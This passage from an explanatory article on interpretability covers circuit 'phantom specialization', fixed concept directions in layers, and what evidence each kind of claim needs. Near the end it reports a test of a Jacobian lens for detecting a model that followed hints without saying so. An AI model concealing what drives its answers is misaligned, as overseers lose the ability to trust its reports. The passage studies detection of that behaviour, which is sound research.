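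The researchers then tested whether the connections found in only one band specifically helped that band. They started with the connections shared by all conditions, added those unique to one band, and measured accuracy on every band. The added connections helped the other bands 81 to 97 percent as much as their own, depending on the model. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the full circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization" because the circuits look specialized but function the same way.

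Their method can detect real differences. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one that required copying from the prompt and one that required recalling a memorized answer, and used the same method to find that the circuits for these rules differed in both structure and function. On the original task, they could still have missed an advantage of less than about one to three percentage points, and they didn't examine individual token positions or features within a component.

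The parallel with token lists is useful but incomplete. A circuit search makes many arbitrary choices between connections that can replace each other, while a lens always gives the same list for the same state. Researchers can also run a circuit and measure its accuracy, which they can't do with a list of words. The closest equivalent is to swap the hidden states behind two prompts' lists. If each state works as well in the other prompt as the original state did, and a state from an unrelated prompt doesn't, the difference between the lists is also a kind of phantom.

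### Do concepts have fixed directions?

If every concept had one direction in a layer, researchers could measure that direction on any prompt and worry less about changing lists. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that a transformer's structure makes such invariance necessary. Their theorem covers any feature that a linear map, such as the unembedding matrix, can decode in every context. There must then be a fixed vector w for which

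w · h(c) = g(f(c))

where h(c) is the state in context c, f(c) is the feature's value and g turns that value into a number. If two contexts have the same value, subtracting one equation from the other gives

w · (h(c₁) − h(c₂)) = 0

The two states can therefore differ only in directions perpendicular to w. In the simplest case, each state is a multiple of a fixed direction plus a remainder perpendicular to it.

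The algebra is sound, but most of the conclusion is already in the assumption, because a feature that one linear map can decode in every context has a fixed decoding direction by definition. The theorem doesn't show which concepts meet that condition in a particular model. Saurez and colleagues also note that features the model uses to direct attention may lack this invariance, and that a feature may need several dimensions.

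One of their experiments shows why the condition matters. They trained a small transformer on modular division and replaced its linear output step with a small neural network. In some runs, the model reached about 95 percent accuracy, while a linear probe on the states fed to that network reached only about 20 percent. Evidently, a linear decoder can miss an answer that a nonlinear network can use. The middle layers of a language model also feed into nonlinear networks, so they could contain information that a linear decoder would miss.

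Other results do suggest that many directions are shared. Saurez and colleagues used the states for country names to classify descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower", with no training on the descriptions. With five countries to choose from, the best attention head was right 83 percent of the time in Llama-3-8B and 38 percent of the time in GPT-2 Small. Choosing the best head inflates these scores somewhat, but the Llama result is far above the 20 percent expected by chance.

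Nanda gives a reason to expect shared directions for some concepts and not for others. Many parts of a model may need the information that Michael Jordan is connected with basketball, and a consistent direction lets them all use it. If only one circuit produces a concept and only one other circuit uses it, the concept could instead have a direction that only those two circuits use. A lens built from average effects would probably miss that direction.

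Even a fixed direction doesn't guarantee a stable top-k set. In the toy vocabulary with "Paris", "Rome" and "the", "Paris" entered the top two although its own score never changed. A researcher who thinks a concept has a fixed direction should therefore measure the state's component along that direction, and compare it with the components for control concepts, before relying on whether a token is in the top k.

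### Evidence for each kind of claim

Zhang and colleagues complain that surveys of interpretability often fail to distinguish diagnosing a model from intervening on it. Researchers make the same mistake when they use one token list to support several different claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This state gives "France" a high score | The readout, the exact lens, and a check that the code reproduces the model's real output at the last layer |
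| This state contains information about France | A higher score than other countries get, and agreement from a second decoder |
| This layer represents the landmark's country | New prompts that vary the wording, the question and the country separately, with results for unrelated prompts |
| The model uses that information | Patching, ablation or swapping on the prompts the claim covers, with random directions and other concepts as controls |
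| Two prompts lead to different content | A state swap that changes the relevant answer when a swap between paraphrases doesn't |
| The content is specific to one model | The same prompts in other models, with evidence that the lens works in each |
| The layer does not contain the information | Failure of several decoders, including nonlinear ones, that can find the same information where it is known to exist |

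Prompt invariance matters most for claims about what a layer represents. Reporting a score doesn't require the list of decoded tokens to stay the same across prompts. Neither does a causal claim, but its interventions have to work across the prompts it covers.

A readout used to detect hidden behaviour should also do better than a method that sees only the text. In a comment on *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, one reader describes testing a ready-made Jacobian lens for Qwen2.5-7B on a model that sometimes followed hints without saying so. The lens scored 0.746 on new data, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance.

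The hardest claim to support is that a layer lacks some information, because a token can be missing from the decoded output for many other reasons. Even when several decoders fail to find the information, the result applies only to the positions and prompts that the researcher tested.
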